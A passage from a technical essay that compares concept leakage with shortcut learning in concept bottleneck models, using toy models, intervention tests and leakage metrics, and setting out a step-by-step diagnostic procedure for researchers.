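The table gives each model's accuracy on familiar data, on new data where the background matches b only half the time, and on familiar data after a person sets every annotated concept to its true value. The last column gives the amount of leaked information about the label in the familiar data.

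| Model | Familiar data | Background at chance | Concepts corrected | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Leaks b | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0.5 bits |
| 2. Leaks the background | 97.5% | 75% | 75% | 0.36 bits |
| 3. Uses the background openly | 97.5% | 75% | 97.5% | none |
| 4. Uses b openly | 100% | 100% | 100% | none |

When a is absent, the answer is "no" and every model gets it right, which contributes 50 percentage points of accuracy. When a is present, models 2 and 3 rely on the background. They are right in 95% of these cases on familiar data, which adds 47.5 points, and in half of them when the background predicts no better than chance, which adds 25 points.

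Model 1 leaks, but a change of background doesn't affect it. Model 3 has no leakage, but it fails when the background changes. So neither failure implies the other, though they can occur together, as they do in model 2.

Leakage scores do not show which models have a shortcut. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* measures leakage as accuracy above the best that the true concepts allow. By that measure, model 1 leaks the most, with a surplus of 25 points, yet of the two leaky models it is the one that still works on new backgrounds. Model 2 has a surplus of 22.5 points and model 3 has none. When the background predicts the label no better than chance, model 2's surplus falls to zero, and so does I(Y; Ĉ | C). Its encoder still stores the background in the value for a, but both measures count extra information only if it predicts the label in the data used to compute them.

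Some real experiments resemble these cases. In Mahinpei and colleagues' task with three random numbers, the label depended on all three concepts, so the missing concept that leaked was a core feature, as in model 1. The Post-hoc CBM that used "beach" and "lake" to recognise waterbirds is closer to model 3, although its soft scores may leak as well. Model 2 is harder to document. Tong and colleagues suspected something like it when gender influenced their model's predictions, but they had no true concept values to check this against.

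### An intervention as an o.o.d. test

The best argument for calling leakage a shortcut is that it meets every part of the definition if we treat the label predictor as a separate model, with concept values as its inputs. In model 1's training data, a value of 1.0 always goes with the label "yes". Nobody intended the difference between 0.9 and 1.0 to matter, since both mean that a is present. After a person corrects a, a value of 1.0 goes with "yes" only half the time, and accuracy falls to 75%. The label predictor relied on an unintended feature of its inputs, did well on data like its training data, and failed when the link between that feature and the label changed.

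Verghese and colleagues similarly argue that correcting a concept during an intervention while leaving the side channel unchanged can produce a combination that is out of distribution for the label predictor. They hypothesise that their additional loss, L_mono, helps because it exposes the label predictor to varied combinations of correct and incorrect concept values. If so, the loss works much like training on pictures in which bird and background vary independently.

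Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a good o.o.d. test: the data must clearly shift, the intended solution must be well defined, and most current models must perform poorly on it. Interventions on model 1 meet the first condition, because the value 0.9 disappears and the share of inputs with a value of 1.0 doubles from 25% to 50%.

The second condition is a problem when concepts are incomplete, because the corrected value of a does not determine the label. An ideal model that used only a would also be right 75% of the time. After correction, model 1 therefore loses its advantage over that ideal model but does no worse than it. The corrected model also did no worse than the ideal in Verghese and colleagues' constructed example. Correcting a concept there raised the squared error from 0.05 to 5, but the best possible predictor that used only the named concept would have had an error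 of 25.

But a leaky model can also do worse than a model confined to its named concepts. Suppose b is present in only one in ten of the inputs with a. A model using only a would always predict "no" and be right 95% of the time. After correction, model 1 would predict "yes" whenever a was present and be right only 55% of the time. The leaky model therefore fails the test that the intended use of the concept passes, even though the leaked information concerns a core feature. This case best supports Verghese and colleagues' comparison with shortcut learning.

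The third condition does not hold in general. When Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on all 112 bird attributes, every leaky design he tested became more accurate with corrections, so a leaky model can pass an intervention test. A model can also fail the test without leaking, as the model with two inverted concepts did when a person corrected only one of them. Failing the test therefore does not show that a model leaks, even if it counts as evidence of a shortcut.

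In an earlier paper, *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) connect leakage with changed data in a different way, calling leakage "a special form of domain shift". In their account, some properties vary in the training data while others stay fixed, and the two groups are statistically related. In their odd-and-even digit example, an encoder learns "is 4" and "is 5" from pictures of those two digits and then receives pictures of other digits. As a remedy, they propose that the model reject a picture if its representation lies far from those of the training classes, or if the model cannot reconstruct the picture well.

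This account explains how a concept value can carry information about things the encoder never saw, but it does not cover all leakage. In model 1, b varies in the training data and the leak occurs on new photographs from the same source, so there is nothing unfamiliar to reject. Marconato and colleagues also argue that more concept supervision makes leakage worse, because a representation that matches the known properties better carries more information about related ones. But under the usual definitions, information that the true concept carries about another property is not leakage, so an encoder that returned exactly the true concept values would leak nothing, even if the concepts were strongly related to other properties.

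### Different causes and different remedies

The reply to the o.o.d. argument is that changing the background and correcting a concept make the prediction fail for different reasons. When the background changes, the whole model receives a new kind of photograph. Model 2's encoder still registers the background correctly, but the background no longer indicates b. When a person corrects a, the photograph stays the same and still shows b. The prediction fails because the number for a also carried information about b, and the correction overwrote both.

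The remedies for leakage and shortcut learning have different effects on model 2. The remedy for leakage is to move the background feature out of the value for a and into a separate component. A person can then correct a without erasing the background feature, so accuracy after correction rises from 75% to 97.5%. But the model still depends on the background, and its accuracy still falls to 75% when the background is at chance.

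The other remedy is to rebalance the training data so that the background matches b only half the time. The background then no longer helps the model, and the shortcut disappears. But joint training still rewards any extra information about the label, so the encoder may start storing b in the value for a. That would produce model 1, which is right 100% of the time against any background and 75% of the time after correction. Each remedy solves one problem but can leave the other completely unsolved, which is good evidence that the two have separate causes.

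This supports Espinosa Zarlenga's warning about origins. A developer who blamed leakage for model 3's failure on new backgrounds would find no leakage to remove, and the fault would remain in the data. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, a 2026 paper, draws a related distinction between misrepresented concepts and leakage. An encoder can misrepresent its concepts because its concept training data differ from the task data, even while the leakage score the paper uses for comparison stays at zero. Conversely, the label predictor may still exploit leaked information when the encoder represents its concepts faithfully.

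The separation also shows a gap in Espinosa Zarlenga's idea of benign leakage. His sufficiency condition does not require the label information in the residual, the part that an intervention leaves alone, to be about core features. Suppose b is out of view in every photograph, so the background is the only clue to it. A residual that stores the background satisfies sufficiency exactly, with 0.36 bits on each side of the formula. Training with L_int would encourage the model to store the background, and an intervention on a would leave it intact. The leakage would be harmless to interventions, but the model would have learned a shortcut, so benign leakage is not necessarily safe on new data. Espinosa Zarlenga says he does not try to answer concerns about shortcuts, so this is more a limit of his definition than an error.

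### What the word "shortcut" has to mean

Much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in Geirhos and colleagues' original paper. Their taxonomy defines shortcuts partly by their failure to transfer, but elsewhere they write that "by itself, generalisation is not a part of shortcut learning". On this second view, the essential fault is a mismatch between the intended and learned solutions, which researchers usually discover through poor generalisation.

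In one of their examples, rats seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. Their apparent skill disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. If each colour of paint had kept its own smell everywhere, the rats would never have failed. Their strategy would still have been a shortcut in the sense of an unintended rule, but not in the sense of a rule that fails to transfer.

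The choice of meaning decides which of the leaky or background-dependent models has a shortcut:

| Meaning of "shortcut" | 1. Leaks b | 2. Leaks the background | 3. Uses the background openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended rule | yes | yes | yes |
| A rule that fails when the background changes | no | yes | yes |
| A rule that fails when someone corrects the concepts | yes | yes | no |

The first meaning combines two intentions. One is that the model should predict from the object and not its surroundings, which model 3 fails to do. The other is that it should predict only through the named concepts. Model 1 does predict from the object, but not only through those concepts. A developer may care about both violations, but calling them both shortcuts hides which one has occurred and wrongly suggests that model 1 should fail in new surroundings.

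Even the first meaning does not cover all leakage. Suppose that model 1's label predictor answered "yes" to any value above 0.5. It would ignore the difference between 0.9 and 1.0, and its accuracy would be 75% with or without correction. The encoder would still leak half a bit, but no decision rule would use it. The claim that all leakage is an instance of shortcut learning is therefore too strong under any of these meanings. It is more defensible to say that relying on leaked information is a shortcut in the broad sense, and sometimes also in the narrower sense of failing to transfer. Verghese and colleagues' wording, which refers to how an expert would use a concept, fits the broad sense. Espinosa Zarlenga's separation is more useful for predicting how a model will behave on new data.

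### Leakage needs a name

Research on leakage usually studies concept bottleneck models, but the definition requires only a named value and a true answer to compare it with. A hidden unit in an ordinary network may mix information about wings, beaks and water, and nobody calls this leakage. The same mixture becomes a fault if a researcher labels the unit "black wings" and others rely on the label.

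Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) formalize this idea in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*. They argue that a representation is interpretable only if the particular person receiving it can understand it. Their framework covers both models that predict through concepts and tools that extract concepts from a trained network to explain it. For models that predict through concepts, the concept values they use must match the person's vocabulary. For extraction tools, only the extracted concepts must match, and the network's own values can mean anything.

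They treat leakage as a lack of disentanglement. A value is disentangled if it stays the same whenever the property it represents stays the same, even if other properties are forcibly changed. Model 1 fails this condition because changing b while a remains present moves the value for a from 0.9 to 1.0. Model 2 fails it when the background changes. The condition applies whether the value came from a bottleneck or from an explanation tool.

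Sparse autoencoders are an important case outside concept bottlenecks. They rewrite a language model's internal activations as combinations of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers often name a feature after the texts that activate it, then steer the model's output by strengthening or suppressing that feature. Espinosa Zarlenga compares his localisation condition with the aim of finding features that each respond to a single concept. He considers steering with such features a form of benign leakage because the edit changes one known component and leaves other information in the model.

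The evidence suggests caution about feature names. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that researchers find features by observation but use them for intervention. It uses two features, ranked first and 23rd of 39 by a discovery score, to illustrate that a higher score need not mean a larger effect when someone edits the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering effects vary between inputs and sometimes go against the intended direction. It also notes that editing a feature can change behaviour in ways that can't be predicted from the texts that activate it.

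These results resemble intervention harm, but they don't establish leakage. A feature could respond to exactly one concept and still have different effects in different contexts, because the rest of the network uses it differently. Researchers also often have no true values to compare the feature with. In a concept bottleneck model, they name and annotate the concepts first and then train the model's values to match, whereas with a sparse autoencoder they usually find a feature first and name it afterwards. If a feature called "black wings" also responds to hooked beaks, a researcher can conclude either that it leaks or that it has the wrong name.

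Leakage and shortcuts also differ in that relabelling a value can remove leakage but not a shortcut. If a developer relabelled model 1's value as "0 for no a, 0.9 for a alone, 1.0 for a with b", the value would contain only what its label described, so the leakage would be gone without any change to the model's parameters. A person who followed the new scale could correct the value without losing b. Relabelling model 2's value as "a and the background" would remove its leakage too, but the model would still fail when the background changed. To remove that shortcut without changing the model, the developer would have to change the task, just as sorting photographs by habitat makes the background a core feature. Both faults depend on what people intend, but leakage depends on what they say a value means, while a shortcut depends on what they want the model to do.

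### Can leakage make a shortcut worse?

Although leakage and shortcut learning are separate faults, leakage can let a model use the background as a shortcut, which a bottleneck with accurate, hard concepts would otherwise prevent. Without leakage, a model that used only a would be right 75% of the time on any background. Model 2 is right 97.5% of the time on familiar data and 75% when the background matches b only at chance. It does worse than the leak-free model only if the correlation reverses. If the background matches b in only 5% of photographs, model 2's accuracy falls to 52.5%.

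In that situation, correcting a raises accuracy from 52.5% to 75% because it overwrites the misleading background along with everything else in the value. On familiar data, the same correction lowered accuracy from 97.5% to 75%. If the background were in a side channel instead, correcting a would not remove it, and accuracy would stay at 52.5%. A side channel protects leaked information from corrections whether that information is useful or misleading.

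Leakage can also make a shortcut harder to find. Enouen and Galhotra argue that models with automatically discovered concepts make shortcuts explicit, whereas shortcuts in standard concept bottleneck models can be "hidden among other concepts". A user who sees "background" in model 3's list can delete it, but model 2's list contains only a, and deleting that would remove the one concept the model needs.

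Enouen and Galhotra also write that ordinary retraining can let unwanted correlations "leak back" into a model after users delete the background concepts. But their experiments do not show that concept leakage is the cause. Replacement concepts such as "water" and "bamboo" would carry information about the background even if their scores were perfectly accurate, and the experiments do not separate this legitimate information from any extra information in the scores.

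Leakage can even keep a model from using a shortcut. Suppose model 3's encoder also stored b in the value for a. The label predictor could then use b and ignore the named background, and its accuracy would be 100% however the background changed. Removing the leak and retraining the model would bring the shortcut back, because the background would again be the best available clue to b.

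## How can a researcher tell a general failure from a concept-specific one?

When a concept-based model fails on new data, a researcher can't tell from the wrong labels alone whether a shortcut, leakage or both caused them. A failure is general if an ordinary network trained on the same data would share it, and concept-specific if it depends on how the model represents or uses its named concepts. No single test separates the two, but the researcher can narrow down the cause by taking the following seven steps in order.

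### Train a network without concepts

The researcher first trains an unconstrained network on the same pictures and labels as the concept-based model, with the same starting weights and training schedule but no concept loss. Parisini and colleagues, in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, recommend such a network as a guide to the best accuracy the data allow. It also serves as a control. If it fails as badly as the concept-based model, the failure doesn't require named concepts. If it doesn't fail, something about the concept-based design contributes to the failure, but the comparison doesn't show what.

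A researcher can build this control in two ways. One is to set λ, the weight on the concept loss, to zero, which keeps the architecture the same, including the narrow layer that held the concepts. The other, used by Kalampalikis and colleagues in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, is to attach a classification layer directly to the image features, which removes the narrow layer. If a model with ten concepts fails more often than the network without the narrow layer but no more often than the one with λ at zero, the likely cause is that all the information has to pass through ten numbers, rather than that those numbers were trained to match concepts.

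### Test both networks on changed data and by subgroup

The researcher then needs to test both networks on out-of-distribution data that changes the suspect feature and as little else as possible, and to measure accuracy separately for each subgroup. The unconstrained network won't always do better. On TravelingBirds, where Koh and colleagues shuffled the backgrounds, the unconstrained network made more errors than any of the concept bottleneck models, so using concepts reduced a general failure.

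When Tsoy and Konstantinov compare training with and without a spurious correlation, they change nothing else. They train the networks in parallel on matching batches with identical settings, because small changes in the procedure can alter what a network learns. This lets them divide the damage between the feature extractor and the classifier. If E(clean, skewed) is the error of an extractor trained on clean data (without the correlation) and a classifier trained on skewed data (with it), the total damage splits into two parts:

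E(skewed, skewed) − E(clean, clean) = [E(skewed, skewed) − E(clean, skewed)] + [E(clean, skewed) − E(clean, clean)]

The first bracket is the part due to the extractor, and the second is the part due to the classifier. A researcher could apply the same method to a concept encoder and a label predictor.

If the suspect feature is one of the model's named concepts, the researcher can retrain the model without it. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports this test on waterbirds and landbirds for two kinds of concept bottleneck model. Retraining with only the bird concepts raised worst-group performance by 0.06 to 0.13. Retraining with only the background concepts lowered it by 0.08 to 0.12 but largely preserved accuracy on the training groups. Performance changed in the same direction for both designs, which suggests the cause is a correlation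 in the data rather than a fault in either design.

### Give the label predictor the true concepts

A researcher can separate errors in the encoder from errors in the label predictor by replacing every predicted concept value with the true one. If this restores most of the lost accuracy on the changed data, the encoder was getting concepts wrong there, perhaps because it had learned a shortcut or because the new pictures are harder to read. If accuracy stays low, the label predictor may rely on a concept such as "lake" whose link to the label has changed, or the concepts may lack information the task needs.

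The same replacement on familiar data is a test for leakage. Parisini and colleagues define an intervention score,

S = A_ref − A_true

where A_true is the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when it receives the true concepts. A_ref is the accuracy of a label predictor of the same type trained on the true concepts from the start. Subtracting from A_ref means that the score doesn't count errors which a label predictor of that type would make anyway.

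Poor performance after corrections can have causes other than leakage. If the encoder detects a concept badly, the label predictor may have learned to ignore that concept, and it would then perform below A_ref even if nothing had leaked. The same can happen if the encoder has inverted a concept and the label predictor has learned to compensate. Parisini and colleagues' claim that poor performance always indicates leakage is therefore too strong, though they are right that good performance does not rule it out. The researcher should check concept accuracy before attributing a high score to leakage.

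### Compare soft with hard values

If soft values give higher accuracy than hard ones, the label predictor is using information that rounding removes. That information may be leaked, but it may also reflect the encoder's uncertainty about the concepts. For example, if the encoder is 95% sure of one concept and 55% sure of another, the label predictor can reasonably give the first more weight. Rounding removes this difference in confidence.

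Parisini and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on three artificial datasets, using a high λ for the soft models. Each cell shows label accuracy with soft values first, then with hard values.

| Condition | Numerical data | Flat shapes | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task, all concepts | 98.8% / 99.0% | 93.5% / 94.4% | 100% / 100% |
| About a third of concepts removed | 79.9% / 78.7% | 68.2% / 70.1% | 67.5% / 65.3% |
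| Label predictor too simple for the task | 77.6% / 71.3% | 98.3% / 92.8% | 99.8% / 85.4% |

Soft values had a clear advantage only when the label predictor was too simple. When concepts were missing, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate, but the researchers' leakage scores were usually higher than with a full set of concepts. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a soft model doesn't leak.

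The hard models used independent training and the soft ones used joint training, so a difference in their results could come from the rounding, the training method or both. A cleaner test is to keep one trained encoder fixed and fit two label predictors, one to its raw outputs and one to its rounded outputs.

### Correct one concept at a time

Correcting one concept at a time can show which concept carries the extra information. It helps to count corrections of wrong values separately from corrections of values that already rounded to the right answer. If changing 0.9 to 1.0 often turns a right label into a wrong one, the label predictor was using the difference between the two values, even though they are supposed to mean the same thing.

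A single correction that lowers accuracy is weak evidence of a concept-specific failure. In Kalampalikis and colleagues' tests on bird photographs, some corrections reduced the accuracy of both a standard soft model and a model with hard values. The label predictor may never have been trained on that combination of right and wrong concepts. For concept embedding models, Parisini and colleagues don't accept performance after corrections as a measure of interpretability, because leaked information in the vectors can survive a correction.

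### Estimate what the concepts leave out

An incomplete concept set and an overly simple label predictor reduce accuracy and raise leakage scores in similar ways. To find out whether the set is complete, Parisini and colleagues advise training several label predictors on the true concepts, starting with a linear one. If only the linear one does badly, the set may be complete but the linear predictor too simple. If even very flexible predictors do badly, the set is probably missing information.

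Kalampalikis and colleagues report the accuracies needed for such a comparison on four tasks. Two of the tasks use the same clothing pictures, one with concepts missing and the other with concepts about seasons added.

| Task | Unconstrained network | Linear predictor on true concepts | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, incomplete concepts | 92.7% | 60.0% | 91.2% |
| Clothing, complete concepts | 92.7% | 100% | 92.0% |
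| Bird species | 74.9% | 100% | 73.8% |
| Smiling faces | 78.5% | 84.5% | 79.3% |

The concepts in the first row are clearly incomplete. For instance, T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all count as "tops", so the concepts alone aren't enough to distinguish them. The 100% for birds needs more caution, because the species-wide annotations work almost like a code for the species.

To test whether the concepts are complete, a researcher can train one predictor on the true concepts and another on the concepts and the picture together. If the second does better on new data, the difference is an estimate of the information missing from the concepts, I(Y; X | C). This is a better test than comparing the first predictor with an unconstrained network, because the picture could contain something the concepts lack even if that network does worse, as it did with the smiling faces.

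### Repeat with different seeds

A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights. Runs of the same design with different seeds can differ enough to be mistaken for different designs. On the incomplete clothing task, one model that discovers links between concepts averaged 68.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 14.7 percentage points, so a single run could have made it look far better or far worse than its average.

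The researcher should therefore repeat the earlier steps with several seeds and compare the differences in results between designs with the differences between runs of the same design. Espinosa Zarlenga's comparison of concept weights included such a baseline, the overlap between two independent models with different seeds. Without it, a reader could not tell whether the leaky model's overlap was large.

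### Scores for single concepts and pairs

The steps above mostly measure accuracy, while most leakage measures estimate information. Parisini and colleagues give each concept a concepts-task leakage score (CTL) and each pair an interconcept leakage score (ICL). With c for a true concept, ĉ for the model's value, y for the label and H for uncertainty, these are

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

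ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

The a-and-b encoder's value carried 0.811 bits about the label and the true concept carried 0.311 bits, so the encoder's CTL is 0.5/0.811, or about 0.62. A model's overall scores are averages over its concepts or pairs. If the same encoder also returned 99 other concepts without leakage, the average CTL would be only about 0.006, so a researcher also needs the scores for single concepts to find the one that leaks.

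CTL compares only the amounts of information, not what the information is about. Suppose the encoder stored only b in the value for a. Since a and b are equally informative about the label "a and b", the two terms would cancel and CTL would be zero, even though the value would be unrelated to a. Concept accuracy would reveal the problem because it would be 50%.

Parisini and colleagues say that one model leaks more than another if both its scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other about the same. If one score is higher and the other lower, the rule doesn't determine which model leaks more. They estimate the information from distances between neighbouring data points, a method that becomes unreliable when a representation has many dimensions. For concept embedding models, they therefore compare models with one another without subtracting the information in the true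 concepts.

They compared both scores with the intervention score on six datasets, using 60 or 70 trained models for each. Correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.48 to 0.86 for ICL. This is reasonable support for both scores, although the intervention score is itself an imperfect sign of leakage. An older measure, the oracle impurity score, trains small networks to predict each true concept from the value for another. It correlated with the intervention score less well than CTL did on all six datasets, but slightly better than ICL did on three. Its more serious defect is that it was well above zero even for hard models, which Parisini and colleagues regard as free of leakage.

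### Information beyond the true concepts

Makonnen and colleagues estimate I(Y; Ĉ | C) for the whole concept set by training two classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts, giving probabilities p_b, and the other predicts it from the true concepts and the model's values together, giving p_a. The estimate is the average improvement in log probability over N test examples:

leakage ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ [log p_a(yᵢ | ĉᵢ, cᵢ) − log p_b(yᵢ | cᵢ)]

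This measure does detect an encoder that stores b under the name a, because b adds half a bit of information about the label beyond what the true value of a provides.

The estimate can be negative if the classifier with more inputs makes worse predictions, even though the true quantity cannot be. Makonnen and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on artificial data with known amounts of leakage. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, followed the true trend most reliably. Random forests often gave negative estimates, and their estimates sometimes barely changed with the amount of leakage. The classifiers' probabilities also have to be well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The researchers used only a basic calibration correction and have not validated the measure on real data.

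They suggest dividing the result by I(Y; X | C), the label information that the concepts lack. The ratio would be the share of this missing information that has leaked, and it equals 1 for the a-and-b encoder. The ratio is undefined for a complete concept set, because both quantities are then zero.

### Surplus accuracy

Kalampalikis and colleagues use a simpler measure, adapted from one that Marconato and colleagues defined in terms of loss:

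Λ = max(A_model − A_best, 0)

A_best is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach from the true concepts. On the incomplete clothing task, the concept bottleneck model exceeded this limit by about 31 percentage points. Correcting its concepts lowered its accuracy to the 60% that the true concepts allow, so the two tests agree. But a linear predictor only approximates A_best. If the label depends nonlinearly on the concepts, a flexible model could exceed the linear predictor's accuracy without any leakage.

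On the other three tasks the surplus was zero, but this does not show that the models were free of leakage. If the concepts are complete, then I(Y; X | C) = 0, which means that a picture says nothing more about the label once the true concepts are known. A model that sees only the picture therefore can't do better than the best predictor from the true concepts. Its surplus is zero whether or not it leaks, apart from luck on a small test set. The same reasoning applies to Makonnen and colleagues' measure. The model computes Ĉ from the picture, so Ĉ cannot contain more label information than the picture does:

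0 ≤ I(Y; Ĉ | C) ≤ I(Y; X | C) = 0

Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of models on complete concept sets that illustrate the problem. The models in each pair are almost equally accurate, but they respond very differently when all their concepts are corrected. ("Raw scores" are the encoder's outputs before their conversion to probabilities.)

| Data and model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention score |
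|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical data, probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| Numerical data, raw scores, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| Flat shapes, raw scores, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| Flat shapes, raw scores, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3D shapes, probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| 3D shapes, probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

The last model labels every picture correctly, but when given the true concepts it is right only about a third of the time. Its surplus accuracy is zero because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. CTL and ICL were higher for the second model in every pair.

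### Accuracy from irrelevant concepts

Debole and colleagues, in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, look for label information where there should be little. They sort the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. They then train one linear classifier on the first ℓ learned concepts and another on the first ℓ true concepts. The difference between their F₁ scores, which combine false alarms and missed cases into one number, is the gap at ℓ. The leakage score averages the positive gaps:

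LEAK = (1/(kZ)) Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0), summed over ℓ = 1, …, k

where Z is 1 minus the average F₁ score of the true concepts, so that the highest possible score is 1.

Because the score includes small subsets, it can detect leakage even when the full concept set is complete. When models predicted gender in photographs of celebrities from 39 other attributes, a standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.41, and VLG-CBM, which gets its annotations from an object detector, scored 0.92.

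A low leakage score can still be misleading. Debole and colleagues note that a linear classifier may miss information stored in a nonlinear form. Sorting concepts by correlation can also group an important concept with the irrelevant ones if it matters only in combination with another. And the gap is positive only if the learned concepts do better than the true ones. On bird photographs, a model that took its concepts from CLIP had a leakage score of 0.01, even though it identified species almost as well as the standard model (F₁ of 0.68 against 0.69) with much less accurate concepts. The true bird concepts probably predict the species too well for the learned ones to beat them.

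None of these measures suits a model with a large side channel, because such a model can legitimately predict better than its concepts alone would allow. For these models, Kalampalikis and colleagues measure the share of predictive power that comes from the named concepts, φ_c/(φ_c + φ_s), where φ_c is the contribution of the concepts and φ_s is the contribution of the side channel. If the share is near zero, correcting concepts will have almost no effect.

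### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, an unconstrained network correctly identifies 90% of birds on familiar backgrounds and 70% on new ones, while a concept-based model drops from 88% to 60%. The unconstrained network loses 20 percentage points and the concept-based model loses 28. Concepts aren't needed to explain 20 of those 28 points, because the network without concepts loses just as many. At most, the other 8 points are due to the concept-based design.

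Even those 8 points could come from random variation between training seeds. Suppose that over five runs the unconstrained network lost 17, 19, 20, 21 and 23 points, and the concept-based model lost 24, 26, 28, 30 and 32. The 95% confidence interval for the extra loss would be about 4 to 12 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. If the average losses were the same but each design had a standard deviation of 8 points, the interval would be about −4 to 20, and the researcher could not claim any difference.

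A researcher can test capacity next by training the same architecture with λ at zero. If its score drops 27 points, nearly all of the extra drop comes from the narrow layer, and widening that layer may help more than any change to the concepts. If its score drops only 20 points, the concept loss is the more likely cause.

Leakage is only one possible reason for the 8-point difference. If correcting all the concepts on familiar backgrounds lowers accuracy from 88% to 78%, the model probably leaks, but the leak may not have caused the difference. To test that, the researcher could refit the label predictor on rounded concept values. If the drop in accuracy on new backgrounds shrank to about 20 points, leakage would be a good explanation. If it stayed at 28, the encoder might be predicting the concepts incorrectly on new backgrounds, and using the true concept values would then restore much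 of the accuracy.

### Why a missing control misleads

A paper that reported only the 28-point loss could easily attribute all of it to leakage. Lipton and Steinhardt point out in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) that researchers often introduce several changes together without an ablation study, which removes the changes one at a time to see which matter. Sometimes a single change produced the whole improvement, and sometimes careful tuning of the training settings did. Their complaint concerns improvements, but it applies equally to failures. A concept-based model may differ from an ordinary network in its loss function, width, annotations and training schedule, and any of these could be responsible for a failure.

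Espinosa Zarlenga fears that leakage could become a convenient explanation that lasts despite being wrong, like the common account of why batch normalisation works. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network during training. People still often say that it works by keeping the distribution of those values stable, although later experiments and theory suggest that this effect is secondary at best.

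Wilson, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), discusses effects that people wrongly think are unique to deep networks. One is benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data perfectly but still predicts new data well. Another is double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. Wilson reproduces both with simple linear models, so properties unique to deep networks cannot fully explain them. He still considers some properties relatively distinctive of deep networks, including representation learning.

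Simple models can serve as a control for shortcuts too. If a linear classifier on the same image features also fails on new backgrounds, the failure may not depend on neural networks or named concepts.

### Shared failures and named features

The unconstrained network might lose 20 points because it relies on the water behind the bird, while the concept-based model might lose 28 because it predicts "webbed feet" incorrectly in the new, darker pictures. Restoring the brightness without changing the background would then help only the concept-based model. Subtracting 20 from 28 would be misleading in this case, because the darker pictures would have caused all 28 points of loss.

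Comparing which pictures each network gets wrong gives some evidence of whether the failures are related. In the invented example, the networks are wrong on 30% and 40% of the pictures with new backgrounds. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 12% of these pictures, and the largest possible overlap is 30%. Some pictures are hard for every model, so a fairer baseline is the overlap between two copies of the same network trained with different random seeds. Even a large overlap would not prove a common cause, because only an edit that changes a single feature can link both failures to that feature.

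People also have to decide what to edit. They have to name the groups for subgroup tests, and define and annotate the true concepts for every leakage measure described here. If nobody thinks to group examples by brightness, subgroup tests won't reveal that a model relies on it. Which features are relevant to the task also can't be determined from the data.
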